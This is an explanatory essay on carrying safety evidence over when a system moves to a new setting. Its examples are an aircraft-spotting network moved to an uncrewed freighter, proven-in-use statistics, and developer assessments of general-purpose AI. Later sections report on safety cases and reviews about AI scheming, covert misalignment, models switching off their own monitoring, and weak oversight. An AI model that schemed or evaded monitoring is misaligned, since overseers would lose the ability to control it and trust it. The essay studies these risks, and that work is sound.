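Suppose the network's developer had prepared a credit table for the airliner, using the FAA's grades and the kinds of evidence AMLAS produces. This is hypothetical, because the 2004 circular assumes conventional software and aviation authorities are still working out rules for machine learning. The last column shows what happens to that credit on the uncrewed freighter.

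| What the evidence has to show | Credit on the airliner | Assumption of use | Work left to the integrator | Does it survive the move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The installed network is the one the developer tested | Full | Nobody compresses or converts the weights | None | Yes |
| The ordinary code that runs the network meets its requirements | Full, for level C | Same compiler and processor; level C is strict enough | None | Partly: the results stand, but level A requires more |
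| The training and test images match the view from the aircraft | Partial | Mostly daylight; the airliner's camera and mounting | Compare images from its own camera | No: mostly night, and another camera angle |
| The network misses few enough aircraft in each lighting condition | Partial | The images match the view from the aircraft | Combine the results for its own mix of day and night | No: the company must test again |
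| Alerts arrive in time on the aircraft's own computer | None | None | Measure the whole chain from camera to output | No credit existed; the company must measure afresh |
| A person notices a missed aircraft and avoids it | None | A pilot is looking out and has time to act | Test with pilots in the cockpit | No: nobody is looking out |

One row still applies in full and another in part. The code's existing test results remain true, but level A adds requirements about how the developer originally worked, and the freighter company may be unable to supply evidence of that afterwards.

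The rows on images and missed aircraft show how one failed assumption can remove credit elsewhere. Adjusting the old miss rates for more night flying is not enough, because the freighter's camera view also changes, so the day and night rates may both be wrong. The company might still use the old results to decide where to test first, but those results would earn no credit under the FAA's rule.

Counting rows is a poor way to judge the freighter's safety, because the missing pilot matters more than all the surviving evidence. A table written by a developer who supplies only the network might also leave out the pilot's role, which comes from the airliner's hazard analysis. The software level offers some protection against that omission. The freighter company can see from the Level C on the data sheet that the first users did not expect a failure to be catastrophic, and can then ask why.

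### A network without a complete specification

A critic could object that the table makes the assumptions look easier to check than they are. An engineer can compare two compiler versions and get a definite answer, but there is no such test for "The images match the view from the aircraft", because nobody can state exactly what makes a patch of pixels an aircraft or which differences between two images affect the network's performance. If the specification is incomplete, the freighter company may meet every written condition and still operate outside the range in which the network works.

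*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) addressed this problem in cars. It proposed separate safety requirements for functions that nobody can fully specify, rather than a ban on them. It also recommended allowing machine learning only in individual components, since most safety techniques need a system with identifiable parts. That rule could allow a network that spots aircraft, but not one that turns camera images directly into steering commands. To make up for the missing specification, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) added requirements for the data and asked developers to show that their tests covered the range of possible inputs. It acknowledged that many of these requirements were still research topics.

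Covering the range of inputs is harder than it sounds. The stop-sign example in AMLAS divides rain, fog and the angle of glare into four levels each, and lighting, obstruction and damage into three levels each. That gives

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728

combinations, and one of the data requirements asks for images of every combination that can really occur. With 100 images for each, a full set would need 172,800 images for one kind of sign. The list also leaves out snow. A developer can add snow, but a user in another country may meet some further condition that nobody listed.

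Stated ranges are still better than no specification. They let a new user quickly reject a model when the new conditions clearly fall outside the tested range, as the freighter's night flights do. They give much weaker grounds for expecting a model to work when the conditions seem to match. The component view is therefore useful for learned models mainly as a way to find evidence that does not carry over.

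Railway engineers developed another approach for equipment such as modems and operating systems. When no complete model of an item's behaviour is available, NEN lets them treat the item as a black box if it performs only part of a safety function. They list the dangerous ways it could fail, as seen from outside. For each failure, they must show that it cannot credibly happen, provide a full safety demonstration, or ensure that something else detects it and brings the system to a safe state in time.

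For the freighter, the first option is ruled out because the network is known to miss aircraft. The missing specification would again be an obstacle to a full demonstration. That leaves outside protection, such as the second detector that the FAA's rule on single failures would probably require anyway. The company would still need to measure how often the network fails on the freighter's own flights. The protection is also harder to design than on a railway, because a train can usually stop but an aircraft has to keep flying. The second system would therefore have to detect the missed aircraft and find a safe direction to turn.

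## The view that a record of safe use carries over, adjusted for the difference

Airliners may have flown with the aircraft-spotting network for years by the time the freighter company buys it. In the credit table above, the network's old miss rates received no credit for use on the freighter because the camera view and lighting had changed. Engineers who work with reliability statistics tend to think that ignoring the old record wastes information. They would keep it and discount it by a calculated amount.

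*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) says that assessors currently either reuse an old record in full or throw it away. Full reuse can make them overconfident. Throwing the record away costs money and adds risk, because the company then has to gather new evidence by flying a network it has not yet shown to be safe.

The network on the freighter has the same weights as the one on the airliner, so years of airline flying would probably have exposed any gross fault, such as a failure to detect a common type of aircraft. Whether the company can rule out other faults depends on which situations the airliners encountered, and how often.

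### Proven in use

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), has long allowed such arguments. It grades safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. A company normally reaches a level by following the standard's development process, but it can instead use a component's good operating history to argue that the component is "proven in use".

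The main conditions are in an IEC explanation of proven-in-use claims, reprinted on the support website of the electronics company Omron. The earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close. If they differ in any way, the company making the claim must show, by analysis and testing, that hidden design faults are unlikely enough for the required safety level. It also needs sound statistics and good failure reporting, and the assessor considers the component's complexity, its novelty and the consequences if it fails.

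The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls these requirements "very demanding". It expects users to have records that separate safe failures from dangerous ones, records of each device's hours of use, a software revision history, and evidence that the new application is "clearly comparable".

For software, IEC (2000) also asks for an unchanged specification, at least a year of service, no safety-related failures, and experience that relates to a known operational profile. Experience counts only for functions the software has performed. If a program has a routine for detecting hardware faults but no fault has occurred, years of service do not show that the routine works.

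The same guide gives a formula for how much failure-free use a company needs. A program that fails with probability *p* on each demand gets through *n* independent demands without failing with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*). If *np* is greater than 3, that probability is below 5 per cent. After *n* demands without a failure, an engineer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that

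*p* ≤ 3 / *n*.

| SIL | Allowed failures per demand | Failure-free demands needed (95%) | Allowed dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion |

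These figures use the strict end of each band. Car makers need fewer hours because ISO 26262 requires only 70 per cent confidence. That reduces the requirement from 30 million hours to 12 million, by the calculation in Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*.

The formula holds only if future demands come in the same proportions as past ones, the demands are independent, and somebody would have noticed any failure. Requiring independence can drastically reduce the number of runs that count. In one of the IEC's examples, a program has run at least 7.5 million times, but the assessor estimates that only one run in a hundred meets the conditions and so counts 75,000.

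Companies have used this argument where the stakes are high. Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, recalls reviewing one case for the US nuclear regulator. A company argued that its software could be used in new power reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure.

The IEC has since become more cautious about software. Its *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) sets separate conditions for reused software and covers claims only up to SIL 2. Until then, the software part of the standard had used conditions from a part that excludes software. The computer scientist Peter Ladkin, who took part in the IEC's work on the subject, called the older conditions "incoherent" in *Modelling and coding guidelines* (2016). According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3*,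 voting closed on 13 November 2026 on a new edition of the guide with a revised annex on "proven in use".

*Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013) uses an invented case to show how differences can be missed when two settings are judged "sufficiently close". A supplier sells a temperature sensor whose software has run for over half a million hours without a failure, which is enough for the lenient end of SIL 1. The sensors normally work at about 100°C. When the temperature occasionally jumps to 500°C, the operators shut the plant down, which restarts the software.

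A new customer's plant reaches the extreme conditions for a few hours every day, still within the sensor's specification. The supplier has also had to fit new supporting chips, which send more error signals in harsh conditions. The software crashes when four signals arrive together for the third time, because its error log overflows. This happens about once every two weeks, roughly 300 times as often as SIL 1 allows. The old record contained hot spells, but never several in a row without a restart.

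### The same network in hazier air

A trained network that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same image. It does not fail at random in the way a worn part does, and chance comes in only through the images it happens to receive. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, therefore defines a model's failure probability as the total probability of all the inputs it gets wrong. If an engineer groups the inputs into situations, this becomes the weighted sum used earlier for day and night flights:

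failure probability = sum over situations of (frequency of the situation × failure rate in that situation).

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) concludes that an assessment must state the operational profile, because the frequencies depend on how people use the software.

For illustration, let the network miss 1 aircraft in 100,000 in clear air and 1 in 1,000 in haze. On the airliner's routes, 1 per cent of encounters happen in haze, so the overall miss rate is

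0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0000199, or about 0.00002.

On the freighter's routes, haze accounts for 30 per cent of encounters, and the rate is

0.70 × 0.00001 + 0.30 × 0.001 = 0.000307, or about 0.00031.

The network fails about fifteen times as often on the freighter as on the airliner, although nobody has changed it. Haze caused about half of all misses on the airliner but causes almost 98 per cent of them on the freighter, so the network's performance in clear air now has little effect on the overall miss rate.

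The number of encounters matters too, as in the earlier classifier example, so an engineer has to convert a limit per flight into one per encounter. Pai gives the example of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. The safety analysis allows the network 4 failures in 10,000 flights. An aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight, so Pai halves the limit to 2 failures in 10,000 encounters. At an airport where an aircraft met eight signs per flight, the network would have to fail a quarter as often at each sign to meet the same target.

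### What a clean record rules out

In practice nobody knows the failure rates in clear air and haze. The freighter company is more likely to have a count of past encounters and a statement that none of them went wrong. Take a better network than the one above, with one million encounters, 10,000 of them in haze, and no misses. (The earlier network would have missed about 20 aircraft in that many encounters.)

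For the airliner's mix of weather, the IEC formula gives an upper bound of 3 in a million. That bound does not apply to the freighter, because the network may have performed almost perfectly in clear air and much worse in haze, where it had only 10,000 trials.

The same reasoning gives a bound for the new mix. Let *p* be the unknown failure rate in each situation and *n* the number of past trials there. The expected number of past failures is the sum of *n* × *p* over the situations. If that sum were greater than 3, the chance of seeing no failures would be below 5 per cent, so the company can be 95 per cent confident that the sum is 3 or less.

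The failure rate in the new setting is the sum of *q* × *p*, where *q* is the new frequency of each situation. Each term equals (*q* / *n*) × (*n* × *p*). No term's ratio *q* / *n* can be greater than the largest one, so

new failure rate ≤ 3 × the largest value of *q* / *n*.

| Situation | Past trials (*n*) | Old frequency ÷ trials | New frequency ÷ trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 990,000 | 0.99 / 990,000 = 1 in a million | 0.70 / 990,000 = 0.7 in a million |
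| Haze | 10,000 | 0.01 / 10,000 = 1 in a million | 0.30 / 10,000 = 30 in a million |

For the old mix both ratios are 1 in a million, which gives 3 in a million as before. For the new mix the largest ratio is 30 in a million, and the bound is

3 × 0.3 / 10,000 = 0.00009, or 90 in a million.

The worst case that fits the record is a network that never fails in clear air and misses 3 aircraft in 10,000 in haze.

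A new record of about 33,000 clean encounters in the freighter's own weather would give the same bound of 90 in a million. A million airline encounters therefore provide as much evidence as about 33,000 freighter encounters, so the record has lost nearly 97 per cent of its value to the company. To return the bound to 3 in a million, the company would need 290,000 more clean encounters in haze and no further testing in clear air.

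The result depends on how the engineer divides up the situations. Suppose that only 100 of the 10,000 hazy encounters were in thick haze, and that half of the freighter's haze is thick. The largest ratio is then 0.15 / 100, and the bound rises to 4,500 in a million, even though the network and the weather are the same as before.

The main difficulty in adjusting a record for a learned model is that reweighting assumes the failure rate within each situation stays the same after the move. That would be exactly true if each situation were a single image, but then hardly any situation would have a record. Broad categories such as "haze" have plenty of trials, but the mix of images within them can change without anyone noticing. A different camera angle, for instance, changes the images in every category.

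This problem is worse for learned models than for conventional software, because small changes to an image can alter a network's answer. Dong and colleagues try to account for this by combining the operational profile with tests of whether the network still answers correctly after small changes to an input. They note that testing based on operational profiles was still at an early stage for machine learning.

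### Adding what an assessor believes

The largest-ratio bound uses only the record, but an assessor often has other reasons for confidence, such as a careful development process or experience with similar systems. Bayesian inference can combine such beliefs with the record, but it normally needs a *prior*, a probability assigned to every possible failure rate before seeing the data. Few engineers can justify a prior in detail, and any details they invent may affect the answer.

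*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires less of the assessor, who states only a few defensible beliefs. The method then takes the most pessimistic conclusion that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) credits Peter Bishop and colleagues with introducing the method. Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Andrey Povyakalo and Xingyu Zhao are among the researchers who developed it.

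In a simple case, an assessor is 80 per cent confident that a system fails at most once in 10,000 trials and has no other beliefs about it. The assessor wants to know how confident to be, after 1,000 clean trials, that it fails at most once in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts 80 per cent on a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 20 per cent just above 1 in 1,000. A system of the first kind would pass 1,000 trials with probability 0.905, and one of the second kind with probability 0.368. The assessor's confidence becomes

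(0.8 × 0.905) / (0.8 × 0.905 + 0.2 × 0.368) ≈ 0.91.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues extend this to an unchanged system in a new setting. Their example is a self-driving car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter without a failure and will now drive there in spring and summer. The assessor supplies the 80 per cent belief for each season, along with 90 per cent confidence that the summer failure rate is no higher than the winter one. Difficult scenarios make up 14 per cent of winter driving but only 9 per cent of summer driving, which supports that confidence.

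With these inputs, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced about 120 summer ones. The benefit levelled off as the winter record grew, because more winter driving does not raise the assessor's 90 per cent confidence that summer is no worse than winter.

The freighter company cannot use this result as it stands, because haze has risen from 1 to 30 per cent of encounters and the company cannot reasonably believe that the new setting is no worse. It could defend the weaker belief that the overall failure rate is at most thirty times the old rate, if the network's failure rate in each kind of weather is unchanged. Thirty is the largest factor by which any situation has become more frequent. But the new camera angle gives the company reason to doubt that the failure rate in each kind of weather is unchanged.

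Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, also found that when trials are not independent, more good results eventually make an assessor less confident, unless the assessor starts with enough confidence. In some cases, a record with no failures gives less confidence than one with a few. This is because a long run of successes is also what one would expect from trials that were nearly copies of one another, such as a thousand video frames of the same approaching aircraft, which are closer to one encounter than to a thousand.

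### Measuring how far apart two settings are

Another approach starts from images of the new setting and needs nobody to label them. A theorem by the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues limits how much worse a model can do after a move:

error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + distance between the settings + λ.

The distance is the largest change in how often any group of images occurs, counting only groups on which two models of the same type could disagree. Engineers can estimate it by training a second model to tell old images from new ones. If that model can't tell them apart, the settings are close. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single model of that type could achieve in the two settings. Calculating λ requires correct labels from the new setting, so in practice people assume it is small.

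The theorem requires much less knowledge than reweighting, but it gives a correspondingly weaker guarantee. In the haze example, if two networks could disagree on exactly the hazy images, the distance is at least 0.30 − 0.01 = 0.29. The theorem then cannot guarantee an error rate below 29 per cent, although the actual rate is 0.03 per cent. It adds the whole increase in the share of hazy images, as if the network might fail on every additional one. Even a distance of 0.01 would be 500 times the network's original error rate.

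Such distances may be more useful as warnings. Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, trained a network to detect planes in about 22,000 images from Southern California and tested it on about 10,000 from Northern California. It was about 93 per cent accurate on the northern images, short of the 98 per cent the operator wanted. The images it got wrong were, on average, further from the southern images than those it got right.

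Cody and colleagues also looked for gaps in the southern images. They sorted each of 12 simple properties, such as average brightness, into low, medium and high, and noted which levels occurred in pictures with a plane and which in pictures without one. Of the 67 combinations in the northern images, 8 never occurred in the southern ones, and all 8 involved pictures with a plane. A similar search over combinations of five values picked out 157 northern images. When the team added these to the training set, accuracy rose to 97 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for the same number of randomly chosen images. Retraining changed the network, so the result does not show that the original was safe to move. It does suggest that engineers can find gaps in a record by comparing simple properties of the old and new images, although they need labels to sort pictures by whether they contain a plane.

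The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim ask when the result of an experiment in one population holds in another. Their basic transport formula is

P\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × P\*(*z*), summed over all values of *z*.

Here *x* is an action, such as installing the network, *y* is an outcome, such as a near-collision, and *z* is a circumstance, such as the weather. The star marks the new setting, and "do" means that someone carries out the action instead of just observing it. The formula weights the effect in each kind of weather in the old setting by how common that weather is in the new one, so it has the same form as the haze calculation.

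Pearl and Bareinboim add a test of whether the formula is valid. The analyst draws a diagram of what causes what and marks every mechanism that may differ between the settings. The formula is valid only if those differences have no further effect on the outcome once *z* is known. That may be a fair assumption for an airline that flies the same aircraft with similarly trained crews on hazier routes.

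The adjustment fails for the freighter because the response to an alert also differs, and that response directly affects whether aircraft come too close. The analyst could include the presence of a pilot in *z*, but the airline record has no flights without one, so the formula would require a number that nobody has measured. The company would at least learn which experiment to run to measure it.

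The diagram can also show that an adjustment is wrong. If the freighter's weather service records thin mist as "haze" and the airline would have recorded it as clear air, some of the rise from 1 to 30 per cent comes from the labels, and reweighting would overstate the danger. These conclusions depend on the diagram, however, and data from the old setting cannot show that the analyst left out a difference.

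### Where the record runs out

All these methods work poorly for very low failure rates. A missed aircraft could be catastrophic on the freighter, and the aviation limit for catastrophic failures is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the detector meets this limit, the company would need three billion flight hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year would take a thousand years, even if the setting never changed. The IEC itself warns that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate in this way. A second detector would allow a looser target for each system, but the company would have to show that haze does not make both fail at once.

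For less demanding targets, a company can build the missing record gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which an operator limits early use and expands it as safe operation improves the conservative predictions. With a bound of 90 misses in a million, the freighter company could expect at most 0.09 misses in its first 1,000 encounters. Whether that is acceptable depends on what else would prevent a collision.

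The record cannot be adjusted to cover situations that the airliners never met. If 1 per cent of the freighter's encounters are with small drones and the airliners never met any, the network could miss every drone and the airliners' record would still be clean. Any safe upper bound on the freighter's miss rate must then be at least 10,000 in a million encounters, and more airline flying would not lower it.

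The record may also leave out some failures. Ladkin asks whether a company's logs can rule out "masked failures", which something else in the system corrected or hid. Analog Devices warns that backup equipment can hide failures and that people often do not report those with minor consequences. On an airliner, a pilot who has already seen the other aircraft may not notice, or bother to report, that the network missed it.

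If the million encounters were counted as clean only because no aircraft came dangerously close, the bound of 3 in a million applies to the network and the pilot together. If pilots catch 99 of every 100 misses, the network alone could be missing 300 aircraft in a million on the airliner's routes, and the bound for the freighter's weather rises from 90 to 9,000 in a million. If nobody knows how many misses the pilots catch, the record provides no useful limit on the network's own miss rate.

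If the airlines had kept the camera footage, they could recover some of this information by running the network on it again and comparing its detections with the positions that other aircraft transmitted by radio. They could then count the network's misses, including those that the pilots caught, but only for aircraft that carried a transmitter.

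## The view that a general-purpose model can be assessed once, by its developer

To adjust a record or check a list of conditions, somebody has to compare the old setting with the new one. The developer of a general-purpose model may have thousands of business customers, many of whom never tell it what they are building. The developer could instead assess the model before release, on behalf of everyone who builds on it.

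### Why the developer should do it

Suppose a small company builds an assistant for pharmacists on a large language model. The company can check whether the assistant reads prescriptions correctly, but it would find it much harder to learn whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent or might try to switch off its own monitoring. To study those dangers, testers may need to retrain the model, and they need specialists, a lot of computing power and results from earlier models for comparison. The developer has the model weights needed for retraining, and usually has the other resources too. It can also see requests from many customers, so it may notice a pattern of misuse when the pharmacy company would see only a single odd request.

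Repeating the work would also take a lot of labour. A team of six outside reviewers recently spent about four person-months on a published safety case for one model, mostly reading and criticising the developer's argument. If a thousand customers each did the same, they would spend more than 330 person-years in total, and they would still lack the developer's internal documents.

The case for a single assessment by the developer is persuasive for dangers that come from what the model can do, because every customer gets the same weights. It is much weaker for risks like a wrong dose when a pharmacy uses the model, which depends on the pharmacy's records and on whether the pharmacist checks the model's answer.

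### Evidence that a model is unable

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways a developer can argue that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe: the system is unable to cause one in any realistic setting, control measures such as monitoring would prevent one, the system behaves well even though it could do harm, or credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. The argument from inability is the best candidate for reuse in a new setting, because a monitor protects only the places where someone runs it, and good behaviour in tests may not continue when the inputs change.

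In outline, a developer argues inability like this:

1. A red team, meaning people who play the attacker, works out how users or the model could cause a catastrophe if nothing restricted the model.
2. The team designs simpler "proxy tasks" that a model would have to manage before it could carry out those plans.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after the developer has fine-tuned it to succeed at them.
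4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will not gain the missing ability while it is in use.
6. The red team is roughly as good as real attackers at finding plans.

The evidence carries over because taking tools away cannot make a model more capable. Let *A*(*T*) be the best success rate the model could reach on a dangerous task with a set of tools *T*. A user with more tools can always ignore the extra ones, so if every tool in *T*′ is also in *T*,

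*A*(*T*′) ≤ *A*(*T*).

If the model fails with the best available tools, it will also fail in every product that gives it fewer.

However, a test shows only what the testers achieved, which may fall short of *A*(*T*), the best anyone could achieve. Suppose, for illustration, that a model succeeds at a task in 1 per cent of attempts. Testers who made 50 independent attempts would see no successes with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. A scaffold that made 300 such attempts and could detect a success would find at least one with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Repeated attempts work for tasks such as writing a program, where a computer can check the result. They work less well for an attack on a live network, where the first failure may alert the defenders.

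Clymer and colleagues think this step is hard to justify because a red team is unlikely to find the best scaffold for any task. They suggest that developers either argue that scaffolds will improve only slightly, or watch for progress and reassess. Under the second option, the assessment is valid only until scaffolds improve.

The argument also depends on there being tasks that the model fails. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved, and the tasks could not establish an upper limit on its capabilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgement partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

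A model's failure at a task does not show what it would do if it could succeed. If a customer adds a tool that makes the model capable of the task, the earlier result no longer applies, and it provides no evidence that the model will behave well. Developers do test behaviour separately, but researchers have had to run experiments to find out whether good behaviour in chat continues in agentic use. A model that cannot plan a cyberattack can also still make simple mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder.

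### The European code of practice

The European Union has turned part of this view into a procedure. Independent experts drafted the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm.

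The chapter applies to models rather than to the systems that companies build from them. But under its principle of contextual risk assessment, a developer should consider, as far as it can reasonably foresee them, the system architecture, the other software that may surround the model and the computing power available when the model runs. According to the Code, these things change a model's effects, for instance by making safeguards work better or worse. An assessment before release should therefore cover the likely kinds of reuse, though it cannot cover uses that nobody foresaw.

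A developer sends its assessment to the EU's AI Office as a *model report*, which explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions they would no longer be. These conditions resemble assumptions of use. But a company that builds on the model may never see them, because the Code requires developers to publish a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

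The developer has to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. The Code's examples include:

- one of the conditions in the report has come about
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed, for example through more training, new tools or more computing power
- the way people use the model, or build it into systems, has changed
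- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one
- new findings suggest that the original tests were a poor guide to real use.

A change of use can therefore trigger an update even if the weights haven't changed. A developer that makes the change deliberately must finish the reassessment before offering the changed model on the market, but it may not know about a change made by a customer. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, though there are exceptions, including for models whose capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have stayed the same. A company that modifies a model may take on some duties under the AI Act.

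The Code also lets a developer use one model's assessment to support another's. The developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which has normally been through the full process with an acceptable result. The developer must know the reference model well, including its architecture and safeguards. It must also show that it foresees no materially different ways for the new model to cause harm, that the new model scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks (apart from negligible differences), and that no known difference between the two models would increase the risk. If the new model qualifies, the developer can skip some steps, such as hiring independent evaluators.

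This has the same logic as the inequality above, with a weaker model in place of weaker tools. But it compares two models, and a customer who moves one model to a new setting has no second model to compare. Equal scores also do not show that two models are equally capable if the benchmark has become so easy that both get nearly every question right.

Anthropic has used similar reasoning in its risk reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an assessment of two Claude models that Anthropic also meant to apply to future models within a stated scope. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that research automation by Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable" model posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.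 Extending an argument to weaker models is reasonable, but any weakness in the original argument carries over.

### The review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, concluding that the model could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and enough situational awareness, roughly an understanding of its own circumstances. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on proxy tasks suggested that it lacked at least one of these.

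*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports on the four-person-month review mentioned above. The six reviewers praised the argument's clarity and DeepMind's decision to publish its tests, but they could not tell exactly what system the argument covered, because DeepMind had not said whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffolds, long-term memory, tools and guardrails.

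They also found that the safety case described the model's setting in too little detail. It applied to "internal deployment", but did not fully specify which teams would use the model, what they would use it for, or who would oversee them. It did not specify whether "internal" meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. It also did not define "severe harm" or specify what would invalidate its argument.

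These omissions make the case difficult to reuse. If another Google team wanted to let the model edit Android's code, it could not tell from the published argument whether DeepMind had considered that use. The team would also have trouble deciding how rigorous the evidence should be. The reviewers judged the rigor needed by how severe the harm could be, how widely people were exposed to it and how easily someone could control it. Exposure and control depend on where the model runs.

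The reviewers also disputed the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases no one had hidden anything, but the ordinary checks failed and a bad change reached a powerful system.

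The examples show that the amount of harm can depend more on a system's access than on its skill, and whoever reuses a model decides what it has access to. They do not refute DeepMind's claim by themselves, because both were mistakes and the claim was about deliberate sabotage. Knight Capital's loss was also below the $1 billion threshold that the reviewers set for severe harm.

The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and relied mainly on published documents, so DeepMind may have had the missing descriptions. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. Most customers would know no more than the reviewers.

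### Why METR agreed that Anthropic's risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines several kinds of argument about *misalignment*, in which models act on aims their developers did not intend. It claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment across all settings is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

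In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

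The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

For a customer, it matters which of these grounds supported the conclusion. The model's capability is still limited in the customer's setting, at least until someone adds better tools, but Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use doesn't extend there. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from outside use less likely than from internal use, but it calls mitigation of that harm only "somewhat likely". It also acknowledges in its report that some misalignment may appear only in certain contexts, and may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. A customer with an unusual product could be the first to create such a context.

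Limited capability is also becoming weaker evidence that a model is safe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

Customers have few ways to check any of this. METR's evaluators report in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. The FAA can inspect a supplier's secret code against objectives set in advance, but AI evaluators have no agreed standard. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that others could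 cleanly confirm or refute, and that nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control.

### Safeguards that stay with the product

A customer usually reaches a model through a developer interface, which lets the customer's software send text to the model and receive its answers. The developer's own chat app adds components such as hidden instructions, filters, web search and links to official sources. The customer may get the same weights without some or all of these.

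This difference led to a dispute before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of seven AI platforms, covering 151,872 answers about 63 closely fought races (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). In October, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). In 5.9 per cent, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in ten of ChatGPT's.

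McQue (2026) reported both sides for the US broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit said it had obtained comparable results on the web interface.

If the results were comparable, missing safeguards cannot explain most of the errors. Settling the matter would require asking the same questions through both routes, on the same days and with the same settings. The safeguards might also have worked without making the answers more accurate, since an answer can contain both a link to an election office and the wrong deadline. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) said that the company's safeguards had directed people to reliable sources. Its usage figures came from Claude.ai, as did the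 250,000 conversations Anthropic analysed for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), so they cannot show what voters saw in products that other companies had built on Claude.

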